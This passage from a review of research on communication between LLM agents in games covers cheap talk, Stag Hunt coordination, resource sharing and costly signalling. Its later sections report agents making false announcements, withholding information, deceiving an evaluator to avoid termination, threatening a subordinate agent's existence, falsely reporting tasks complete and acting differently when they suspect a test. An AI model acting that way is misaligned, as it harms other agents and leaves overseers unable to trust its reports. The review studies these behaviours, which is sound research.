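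Experiments on models of this size cannot show how messages would affect a stronger agent. A model that sees that cooperation is always the best move in Harmony won't alternate between moves, so messages can't make it more consistent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it might already be consistent, because it always defects. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. A message would have to change such a model's choice, which is harder than making the choice more consistent. Lorè's earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, also found that messages made play more consistent, but the framing of a game still affected which outcome the agents settled on.

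### One word before a Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let agents communicate much less. Four agents played a Stag Hunt, and each could broadcast one non-binding word before each round. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted a hare instead, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. Allowing the one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%.

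A preprint with the same title, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), gives the increase as 0% to 96.7%. The published abstract doesn't explain the change, but the new figure is almost exactly half the old one, which suggests a change in how cooperation was counted rather than in how the agents behaved. The payoffs in the preprint's appendix also support the higher rate, at least for groups that included models from the same family. In those groups, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%, and the average payoff with messages was 30.0 points with no variation. Over three rounds, an agent can only reach 30 points if all four hunt the stag every time. The mixed groups behind the headline figure can't be checked this way, so the size of the effect there remains uncertain. In both versions, these groups never cooperated without the channel.

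According to the preprint, each mixed group had one agent each from Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, all much larger models than those in Lorè's experiments. The agents soon converged on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, perhaps because they do not name either action.

However, the prompts differed in more than the channel. The prompt without the channel asked agents to weigh the risk that coordination would fail and to predict what the others would do. Only the prompt with the channel made coordination a goal, by telling agents to send a message that would help them coordinate. Some of the increase may therefore come from that goal and not from the messages. A control group that read the same instruction but exchanged no messages would separate the two effects.

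### Words, numbers and noise

A one-word channel works if everyone understands the word. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) studied messages with no agreed meaning. They ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, using the same four types of game as Lorè. Some agents wrote to each other in English, while others were told to communicate using only ten numbers. In the control conditions, agents produced random numbers without being told to communicate, a program inserted random numbers, or there were no messages.

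Each agent's prompt also assigned it a cooperative or selfish personality, which its partner could not see. Buscemi and colleagues report that an earlier study using the same software, FAIRGAME, found that both the language used and the assigned personality can move agents away from the outcomes game theory predicts. Personality had a large effect here too. In one-shot games, two cooperative Mistral agents nearly always cooperated and two selfish ones nearly always defected, regardless of the game or message condition.

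Messages changed the results in most games, but not in a consistent direction. The table gives the average cooperation rate for some of the one-shot games.

| Model and pairing | Game | With English messages | With other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 53% with decimal numbers sent as messages |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Stag Hunt | 4% | 59% with decimal numbers sent as messages |
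| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Prisoner's Dilemma | 33% | above 54% in every numerical condition |
| DeepSeek-V3, one of each | Stag Hunt | 37% | above 81% in all other conditions |

GPT-4o did the opposite in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where messages in English made selfish pairs more cooperative and numbers did not. When a program inserted random numbers, cooperation between two cooperative Mistral agents in the same game fell to about 60%, from at least 85% in the other conditions. In ten-round games, Claude Haiku cooperated more in the final round with any kind of message than with none, and the program's random numbers tended to increase cooperation more than messages the agents wrote.

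All four models mostly sent a few numbers, often taken from the payoffs. In Harmony, where the payoff for joint cooperation was 5, the number 5 made up 65% of the messages GPT-4o sent in one-shot games and 83% in repeated games. It is hard to tell what GPT-4o meant by a 5, if anything.

Receivers did respond to these numbers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's action depended on the number it had received most often. They found a significant link in none of 53 one-shot tests with the program's random numbers, in 21 of 60 when agents had been told to communicate, and in 23 of 57 when agents had only been told to produce random numbers. About three in each set would be expected by chance. The last two results are similar, which suggests that a receiver can react to a regularity in another model's output even if nobody intended it as a signal. The researchers conclude that anyone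 monitoring such channels should look for patterns in the messages rather than effects on behaviour, which vary too much from model to model.

### Agreeing on a plan and then losing it

The agents in these games had only two actions to choose from, but real work more often requires agents to agree on quantities, as when several projects draw on one pool of resources. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies this problem with a game in which two agents share a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has private projects that need particular mixtures. For example, a project might need three wood and two stone, and earn 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent scores in that round. Each game lasts four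 rounds.

The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that every model had solved alone on its first attempt when given all the information. They varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the fully compatible scenarios, both agents could achieve their best individual results at the same time. In the most competitive ones, the best joint score was half the sum of the two agents' best individual scores.

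In the most competitive scenarios, communication raised pairs' average earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible joint score. In the compatible scenarios, it raised them from 56.8% to 87.2%. But even then, pairs found the best joint plan in only 70.2% of rounds, falling short of what each model could work out alone.

Yao and colleagues attribute the loss to failures of *grounding*, the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose. In one such failure, agents agree on quantities to buy and then don't keep to them. A language model that labelled the transcripts found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds in which the pair exceeded the supply. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its own proposal. In others, it noticed a more rewarding option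 and took it.

Agents also stuck with mediocre plans. When a plan had worked but wasn't the best available, they repeated it unchanged in 29.2% of cases, whereas they repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time after overspending. Some pairs accepted the first proposal before either agent had explained what it needed. Others split a resource equally, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. When the best plan favoured one agent, the pair could have taken turns being favoured, but the agent with the higher payoff changed every round in only 2.2% of games.

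A shared history had mixed effects. When the researchers reset one agent's context after each round, GPT-5 mini and Qwen found the best joint plan less often, by 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet did slightly better. But in the compatible scenarios, Qwen did better with resets, probably because an agent that could not remember the last plan had to negotiate a new one.

The pairs did repair obvious failures, scoring something in 83.3% of the rounds after an overspend. In 81.7% of games, they reached the best joint result in at least one round. An overspend is easy to notice because both agents get zero. Agents get no such signal when their plan earns 80 points and 100 were available.

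In a test of whether the agents simply lacked information, a Qwen agent and a GPT-5 mini agent saw each other's projects before they talked. Overspending fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, and needless equal splits nearly disappeared. But the pairs found the best joint plan no more often than before (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9%). They abandoned agreements almost as often, and they repeated mediocre plans about twice as often (46.7%, up from 23.1%). Full information seems to have helped them reach a workable plan early and then stop looking for a better one.

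Yao and colleagues therefore recommend aids that carry an agreement through to the final decision, and prompts for further clarification and counter-proposals, but they did not test these. A model judged which agreements had been abandoned, and its labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well. The paper also doesn't fully separate agents that lost track of an agreement from agents that broke it for gain.

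### When every agent defects at once

Pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model in the most competitive scenarios. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint score, while two Sonnet agents earned 63.7% and two GPT-5 mini agents earned 68.2%. Yao and colleagues think differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same demand at the same time.

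Similar agents can reach the same decision at the same time, as when communicating agents in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at once. None of them got the highest payoff, which goes only to a player that defects alone. Anthropic describes the result in one sentence and does not give the models, payoffs, messages or number of rounds, so the result is a warning about a possible failure but doesn't measure how common it is.

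One possible cause is a known final round. The 2025 preprint of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* includes a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with four players and no messages, in which everyone cooperated at first and everyone defected in the last round. In a two-player version, a Mixtral agent explained that its partner had cooperated twice but that the last round had no future rounds to protect. If copies of a model all reason this way, they will all defect without coordinating. Anthropic's agents may have done the same, though Anthropic's account doesn't say whether they knew when the game would end.

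The preprint also shows how such reasoning can spread into other games through text. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next game. Lessons from the short games advised agents to defect from the first round, which suited games with no way to punish defectors. The agents then played a ten-round game in which they could pay into a common pot and punish those who did not. Agents that carried the full series of lessons into this game earned 27.4% less than agents given none.

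### Where the theory holds and where it fails

Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt is close to the ideal case for cheap talk. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by tricking them into hunting the stag. An agent that expects the others to hunt the stag does better by joining them. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if an agent thinks the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%, compared with the 87.5% that Aumann's example requires. In theory, an agent that announces "stag" therefore has a good chance of being believed, and cooperation did rise. The result also agrees with research on people. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) found that talk improved efficiency when both players gained from the better equilibrium and had limited effect otherwise.

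In the preprint's test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, cheap talk raised contributions to a common pot from 0% to 100%. This result looks more surprising, but the game may not have been a social dilemma, as the preprint describes it. The researchers multiplied the pot by four, so if four agents shared it, as in the paper's other games, each agent got back its own contribution in full. Contributing then helped everyone else without leaving the contributor worse off, so the agents had no reason to break a promise to contribute.

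Buscemi's Stag Hunt is closer to Aumann's. A defector gets 3 points if its partner cooperates and 2 if it does not, so it gains by persuading its partner to cooperate. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. English messages lowered cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish agent for GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek, but they may have done so by being informative. Without messages, Mistral's cooperative agent always cooperated and its selfish partner always defected, which left the cooperative agent with nothing. If the messages revealed the partner's intentions, the cooperative agent could protect itself by defecting too, which would lower average cooperation. In the same game, agents that announce cooperation and then defect would cause the opposite problem. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) found in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* that many agents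 keep cooperating after they have noticed such a betrayal.

Lorè's Harmony results are harder to fit into the theory. In that game, cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does, so an agent has nothing to learn from an announcement, yet messages still raised payoffs. They seem to have corrected the models' poor play instead of conveying information. The rise in cooperation in Lorè's Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to explain, because cooperation can be an equilibrium when agents play repeatedly and don't know when the game will end. But GPT-4o's selfish pairs also cooperated more after English messages in a single round, where a promise should change nothing. DeepSeek's selfish pairs instead moved towards defection, the choice theory predicts. Talk may affect how a model understands its task as well as what it expects from its partner, and whether it raises or lowers cooperation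 then depends on the model.

The failures in the resource game are the furthest from Crawford and Sobel's model. In the compatible scenarios, neither agent had a reason to mislead the other. Even where goals conflicted, an agreement that used up the supply should have been self-enforcing, because an agent that took more than its share would leave both with nothing. The theory assumes that players who reach such an agreement will remember it and act on it, which these agents did not reliably do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that cooperation can fail even when an agent loses nothing by helping, so removing the conflict between agents' interests does not by itself make them work together.

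## Lies, omissions and threats in agents' messages

When an agent abandons an agreement, as some did in Yao and colleagues' resource game, the transcript may not show whether it lost track of the agreement or cheated. To call an agent deceptive, a researcher needs evidence of what it knew or intended when it wrote the message.

### How to tell a lie from a mistake

The table defines four kinds of message by example, using the shared pool of processor hours.

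| Kind of message | Example | What a researcher must observe |
|---|---|---|
| False announcement | An agent that has decided to keep its hours writes "I will contribute" | The message and the sender's plan when it wrote it |
| Broken promise | An agent writes "I will contribute" and later keeps its hours | The message and the later action |
| Misleading omission | An agent asks for 45 hours without mentioning that half its job has already finished | What the sender knew, what it disclosed and what the receiver concluded |
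| Threat | An agent writes "Give me 45 hours or I will delete your files" | The demand, the penalty for refusing, and whether the sender could and would impose it |

An agent that announces an action it doesn't intend to take is being deceptive, even if it later changes its mind and takes that action. A broken promise may not be deceptive, because the sender may have meant it and then changed its plan after reading other messages. A threat doesn't have to be false, since it works by making the receiver expect a penalty for refusing. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents playing the game Among Us, defines deception broadly to include false claims, hidden information and statements that invite a wrong belief.

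Some studies measure deception only by comparing agents' words with their later actions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), an experiment with 20 agents in a sustainability game, follows earlier work in defining deception as a mismatch between stated intentions and later private actions. Under this definition, an honest change of plan also counts as deception. In some conditions the prompt told agents they were allowed to lie, so their behavior in those conditions is weak evidence of how they would act without that permission.

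Controls can help rule out error. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) recommends minimal pairs, two versions of a situation that differ in one small detail, such as whether lying would benefit the model. If a model makes the same false statement in both, the more likely explanation is a mistake. *DecepEval* (2026) applies a similar method to 1,532 test cases in professional settings. Each case has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The task states the relevant facts, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation. The additions increased deception across the nine models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

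### Comparing private plans with public announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, looked for evidence of intent by asking agents for their plans. In each round, five agents privately wrote down what they intended to do and what they would announce. They then took turns announcing, each seeing the earlier announcements, and chose their actions in private. After seeing the results, they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings went into the prompt for the next round.

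An agent broke a commitment when its action differed from its announcement. The researchers called the break premeditated if the announcement had already differed from the agent's private plan, and impulsive if the announcement had matched the plan. The impulsive label also covers agents that had a good reason to change their minds.

The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games of ten rounds, for a total of about 126,000 decisions. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

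| Game | The problem players face | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
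| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone prefers that someone else volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Paying into a shared pot helps the group but costs the payer | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Rewards depend on the lowest effort in the group | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Shi and colleagues found that Claude was perfectly honest in one game and broke at most 61.9% of its announcements in any other, while Llama broke between 10.1% and 98.6%, depending on the game. They write that the same model ranges from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, which slightly overstates their results because the two extremes belong to different models.

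Incentives explain part of this variation. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so ordering it always leaves them $3.80 better off. Each diner also wants the others to order cheaply, so a promise to order cheaply is not believable. In Weakest Link, an agent receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If all five choose an effort of 5, each earns 5, and an agent that drops to 4 earns only 4. An agent that promised high effort therefore does better by keeping its promise if it expects the others to keep theirs. The Claude agents all chose 5 in every round.

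Llama's results in the Diner's Dilemma are harder to explain. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Each gave up $3.80 by ordering the cheap dish, but as a group they earned nearly $3 each, compared with $2 each for GPT-5.2 agents, which promised cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. The two models broke their announcements about equally often, but only GPT-5.2's false announcements served the sender's interests. The rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't show whether anyone gained or lost from them.

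The share of broken announcements that were premeditated also varied widely. It was at least 98% for each model in the Diner's Dilemma, but below half in four of the 17 combinations of model and game that had any broken announcements. The lowest share was 4.5%, for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Some agents became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. They still ordered the expensive dish, but began announcing that they would. In Public Goods, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 agents broke fell from 97% to 5%, but by then they were contributing almost nothing. For Claude agents the share fell from 100% to 8%, and their final payoffs imply that they contributed about two of their five tokens.

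The method may encourage some of the premeditation it records. The agent is prompted to state its planned action and its planned announcement separately, which hints that they could differ. It then sees its plan again before it announces and before it acts. A model that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" may follow the plan partly to stay consistent with its own text. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action, and that their rates are not estimates of deception in deployed systems.

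### When different models share a group

The researchers also grouped one or two agents of one model with agents of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 a round when it announced first, while the others earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and the others earned $2.62. Announcing last gave Llama more information but widened both gaps. When GPT-5.2 and Claude were grouped together, they earned the same amount because both always ordered the expensive dish.

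In the conference listing, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. That is the largest gap possible in the Diner's Dilemma, where everyone pays the same share of the bill and the expensive dish is worth $5 more to whoever orders it. The largest average gap in the paper's full results for that game is 4.49, between a GPT-5.2 agent that announced last and four Llama agents.

An agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, a lone Claude agent earned $8.51 more than the four Llama agents it played with, because it went to the bar while they stayed at home. Its visit didn't reduce their earnings, and groups made up only of Llama agents earned almost nothing in this game anyway.

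Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps in the Diner's Dilemma to different readings of the same messages. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as non-binding. But Llama also ordered the cheap dish when all the other agents were copies of itself that had announced the expensive one, so it may prefer the cheap dish whatever it reads. The researchers' measure of compliance, which counts how often an agent's action matches another's announcement, doesn't settle the question either. When Llama announced first among Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while their orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents came out ahead by 2.85 points, which the explanation does not predict. A control group without announcements would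 show how much the gaps depend on messages.

Whatever the cause, an operator who tests each model only with copies of itself would miss these losses. Five Llama agents playing the Diner's Dilemma together did better than five agents of either other model, but a lone Llama agent did badly among agents of the other models.

### Withholding information

An agent in these games had to announce something, so it could not mislead others by staying silent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where the agents gathered resources for a settlement and could write freely to one another. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and did not mention deception or strategy. The study covers 6,000 agent-rounds, each being one agent's behaviour in one round.

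Deceptive messages made up 28.65% of those sent by agents with fully aligned goals, 21.65% of those sent by competing agents and 19.31% in mixed groups. Cheap talk theory would suggest the reverse, since aligned agents should have the least to gain from misleading one another.

These percentages measure deception per message, so they leave out the times an agent chose not to write. A per-opportunity rate divides the number of deceptive messages by the number of chances an agent had to write. Suppose aligned agents used 90 of 100 chances and competing agents used 40. At the rates above, the aligned agents would send about 26 deceptive messages and the competing agents about 9, a much larger gap than the percentages imply. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern because competing agents withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. The gap in deception between aligned and competing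 agents was 0.65 standard deviations when measured per message and 2.22 when measured per opportunity.

Agents may plan a great deal of deception even when the rate per opportunity is low. Among competing agents, rounds with premeditated deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by about four to one, while among aligned agents the ratio was about one to four. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, agents sent no deceptive message because they planned to withhold information instead. Fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran out of resources.

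The researchers question whether the premeditation in earlier studies, including their own, reflects the agents or the test. They conclude that a test's design shapes which kinds of deception it can measure. If agents must make an announcement, planned deception appears as a false commitment, but if they can stay silent, much of it appears as withheld information. The simulation doesn't establish the stronger claim that the earlier tests created the premeditation they found, because it changed the model, the task and the form of communication at once.

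Silence is harder to classify than a false statement. A competitor that says nothing about its supplies may mislead nobody, because the others may expect it to keep quiet. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving each trading agent a private piece of information, which makes it possible to identify what the agent left out. A model judged whether the agent's public comment revealed that information, withheld it or stated the opposite. Showing agents the history made their public comments more evasive or false. Their public messages were also shorter than their private ones, averaging 40 words compared with 83.5, but length alone is weak evidence of concealment.

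Some omissions are well meant. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows that a particular room is deadly. In 27% of the runs with GPT-5.6 Luna as that agent, it steered the others away from the room without saying why. The study counts this as honest, although the other agents had no reason to give the advice much weight.

### A sender with a commission

A test's scenario can also encourage deception. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), one model played Maya, a Honolulu food blogger, and another played Alex, a tourist looking for authentic local food. Maya knows that one restaurant, Luau, is what Alex wants, but she earns a 20% commission if he books the other, Coco. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025, so its deception rates may not apply to current systems.

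When prompts told Maya to put the commission first and to lie if necessary, Gemini and Claude almost always persuaded Alex to choose Coco. The baseline prompt only asked Maya to balance her business needs against her reputation. Even so, three of the four models recommended Coco in most trials when Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see their past consultations. Claude did so in 85% of these trials. Across the baseline conditions, models that recommended Coco usually persuaded Alex at least 95% of the time.

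However, the baseline is not a neutral test of honesty, because its prompt says that critics have accused Maya of recommending only restaurants that sponsor her, which gives the model a dishonest character to play. Alex's choices are also weak evidence of how easy he was to deceive, because in the version without past consultations, his prompt did not mention the commission and he had only Maya's word to go on. The study uses Crawford and Sobel's formal model with a positive bias, which would push Maya towards Luau, the higher-numbered choice, even though her commission comes from Coco.

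Pham's second game raises similar doubts. An agent had to either confess to an evaluator that it was misaligned or try to deceive the evaluator, and all four models always chose deception. But Pham had told the agent in the prompt that its values were misaligned and that the evaluator could have it terminated. Pham also notes that the analysis of tactics covers only scheming that appears explicitly in the models' reasoning.

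### Cooperating after a betrayal

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir and colleagues examined what happens once everyone can see a lie. They used Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player Stag Hunt, where a hare is worth a safe 3 points and the stag is worth 10, but only if all four players hunt it. They replaced one or two agents with a program that always announced "stag" and always hunted hare. In computer science, a Byzantine component is one that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The study ran 720 five-round trials on three sets of models from six families, with 20 trials per condition for each set.

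One such betrayer makes full cooperation impossible, so an honest agent that hunts the stag always gets nothing. In the first set of models, 98% of honest agents hunted the stag in the first round, before they could have noticed the betrayal. In the next four rounds, 43%, 43%, 27% and 38% did. The paper's headline figure, that 50% kept cooperating, includes the first round. Without that round, the average was about 38% with one betrayer and about 29% with two.

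Models differed sharply from one another around this average. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the trial and earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting the stag and earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that the agents noticed the betrayal within one round. But across all the experiments, Qwen and Llama mentioned betrayal in only 16% to 21% of their reasoning, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the agents that kept cooperating may therefore have overlooked the betrayal or given it little weight. One Qwen agent noted after four failed rounds that another player had repeatedly hunted hare, yet still took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

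Occasional betrayal is harder to respond to. When the program hunted hare only half the time, an honest agent had to be over 60% sure that both other honest agents would hunt stag to expect more than 3 points from doing the same. The honest agents' cooperation fell gradually from 97% to 48%, and the program earned 11% more than the agents it deceived.

The split between models was not entirely stable. GPT-4o always switched to hare after a betrayal in four-player groups, but did so in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players. In some trials it defected in the first round, before any betrayal. Because a fixed program did the betraying, the experiment measures only how models respond to betrayal. Cooperation is also unusually fragile in this game, since one player hunting hare ruins the stag hunt for everyone. Most of the models date from 2024.

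### Who can see whose messages

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a betrayer in which they restricted which messages agents could see. In a ring, each agent saw the messages of two neighbours. In a star, a central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag.

| Who sees what | Prompt describes the arrangement | Prompt does not mention it |
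|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every message | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents that could see only some of the messages cooperated almost perfectly if nobody told them that other messages were hidden. Cooperation collapsed when they were told, and El Mir and colleagues infer that this was because the agents worried about what the unseen players intended. The researchers warn that describing a network to its agents can harm coordination.

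The prompts' wording makes this conclusion less certain. The prompts that described the arrangement also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts omitted that question and the number of players, and removed hidden players' past actions from the history. When everyone could see every message, the two conditions differed only in wording, yet cooperation still differed by 30 percentage points. The question may therefore account for much of the effect by making agents suspicious.

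Even if the effect is real, hiding the network from agents would be a risky way to improve coordination, because agents that don't know they are missing messages can't account for the possibility that a player they can't see is lying.

In a star network, a betrayer did the most damage at the centre, where the other agents could see only its false "stag" message. Honest agents then cooperated 13% of the time, compared with 28% when the betrayer was elsewhere and 24% when there was no betrayer. The star itself had already reduced cooperation, and a betrayer outside the centre made no clear further difference.

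### Managers that threaten subordinates

The research group Compassion in Machine Learning studied threats in *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (2026) and summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. A model working in a fictional office needs another agent, Atlas, to do a simple task, but Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can send Atlas another message, report that the task is complete or report that it has failed. With each message, the model rates its own pressure on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. The model has no instruction to apply pressure.

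In the default version, the model is a colleague who coordinates the work and has no authority over Atlas. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60. When the researchers hid the scale so that it could not suggest threats, the same four models still made them in 109 of 240 conversations. Calling the model a manager raised the number to 166 of 240.

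Some of these messages may have been accurate warnings, because in the scenario Atlas will be decommissioned if it does not do the work. A model that tells Atlas this is applying pressure but not necessarily lying, and it may not be the one that would carry out the penalty. In nearly every conversation, Atlas was Claude Haiku 4.5, so the other Claude models' restraint may partly reflect how they treat a closely related model. Since Atlas always refused, the study cannot show whether threats would make a subordinate comply.

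Only Grok and Gemini falsely reported that the work was complete. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no way to report failure. When they could report failure, Grok made no false reports and Gemini made one. This option prevented most of the lying in this test, but it did not stop the threats. Gemini also lied less when it was not warned that it would lose the account if the task failed, making false reports in only 5 of 30 conversations even when it could not report failure.

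Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently in real work. DeepSeek, the only one of the six whose full reasoning was visible, recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager, and it tended to threaten Atlas's existence in those. It may have made threats more freely because it thought nobody would be harmed. But when the researchers made it a colleague, it recognised the test in only 4 of 30 conversations and its threats stayed almost as severe, so suspicion probably doesn't fully explain them. The same problem affects the experiments by Shi and El Mir, whose prompts tell agents that they are playing a game. A model might treat a false announcement as a legitimate move in the game and still report honestly to a colleague at work.

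## Making messages credible, and steering by what others are shown

Honest agents also suffer when any agent can freely write the same words. Suppose agents ask a scheduler to move their jobs to the front of a shared queue. The scheduler knows that 30% of these jobs are urgent, and it grants priority only if a job is at least 50% likely to be urgent. Priority is worth 10 points to an agent whether or not its job is urgent. If the requests are cheap talk, every agent writes "urgent", so the scheduler's estimate stays at 30% and it refuses everyone, including the agents whose jobs are urgent.

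### A signal that costs less when it is true

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied a similar problem, in which employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. He assumed that education costs more productive people less, counting time and effort as well as money. Employers can then infer productivity from education, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

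Suppose an agent in the queue can send a signal that uses up 4 of its points if its job is urgent and 12 if it is routine. If getting priority is worth 10 points, an agent with an urgent job would gain 6 points by signaling, while one with a routine job would lose 2. Only agents with urgent jobs send the signal, so the scheduler can safely grant priority to every agent that sends it.

In general, if priority is worth *v*, the signal separates the two kinds of job when

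cost if urgent < *v* < cost if not urgent.

If priority is worth more to urgent jobs, each cost has to be compared with the value of priority to that kind of job.

In Spence's own example, workers have a productivity of 1 or 2, and their employer pays them what it expects them to produce. A level *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will reach it. Similarly, if the scheduler can ask for a signal of size *s*, which costs 4*s* or 12*s*, any size between about 0.83 and 2.5 separates the jobs.

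Every size in that range sorts the jobs perfectly, so a larger signal only wastes more points. Raising *s* from 1 to 2 makes urgent jobs lose 8 points instead of 4 and gives the scheduler no extra information. A difference in the points that urgent and other jobs lose is also not enough to sort them if no size in that range is available. If agents could send only signals of size 0.5 or 3, every agent would find the small one worth sending and none would send the large one.

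Signals can also leave all the senders worse off. If 60% of jobs were urgent, the scheduler would grant every request without a signal, and each agent would get 10 points. Once it expects a signal of size 1, agents with urgent jobs get 6 points and the others get nothing. If it expects a signal of size 0.5 instead, every agent sends one, because the scheduler would take a missing signal to mean a routine job. The signals then lower every agent's score and reveal nothing, yet no single agent can gain by not sending one. Spence found both outcomes in his job-market model.

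He also showed that an employer who can tell two equally able groups apart may demand more education from one of them indefinitely. The employer judges each group by its own members' records, and so never sees evidence that the higher requirement is unnecessary. A scheduler that can see which company built each agent could make the same mistake with deposits.

### What could serve as the cost for a software agent

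Spence's model suits agents that an operator copies, resets or renames, because it doesn't depend on reputation. It describes people who apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers rely on the cost of the signal instead.

Message length is a poor signal of urgency because a language model can write a detailed case for a routine job about as easily as for an urgent one. Repeated requests are no better, as the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue showed. A flat fee is the same for both kinds of job, so it works only if urgent jobs gain more from priority. If priority were worth 10 points to an urgent job and 3 to a routine one, a fee of 5 points would be worth paying only for the urgent job. The fee could still favor agents whose operators give them more to spend.

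A deposit can penalize false claims more than true ones if someone checks them later. Suppose an agent stakes 20 points when it claims a job is urgent, and loses the stake after an audit of the job's log for 60% of false claims and, by mistake, 20% of true ones. Its expected loss is 12 points if the job is routine and 4 if it is urgent, as in the example. If the agent lost the stake equally often in both cases, the deposit would be another flat fee.

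Agents could also have a limited quota, such as three priority requests a week. An agent that uses one on a routine job has fewer left for later emergencies. Like a reputation, a quota deters an agent from exaggerating urgency only if it expects to be there later under the same name.

The scheduler could also let an agent agree to have its job cancelled if the job misses the deadline the agent claims. An agent loses little by agreeing if the result would be worthless after the deadline anyway, but an agent with a routine job risks losing a result it could still have used. A contest, such as the tournaments some agents have proposed to settle disputes, would also have to be tied to the claim, since winning a coding contest shows skill, not urgency.

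These suggestions follow from Spence's condition, not from experiments with agents. They also depend on the agent caring about what it gives up, which a prompt alone can't guarantee.

### A reporting rule fixed in advance

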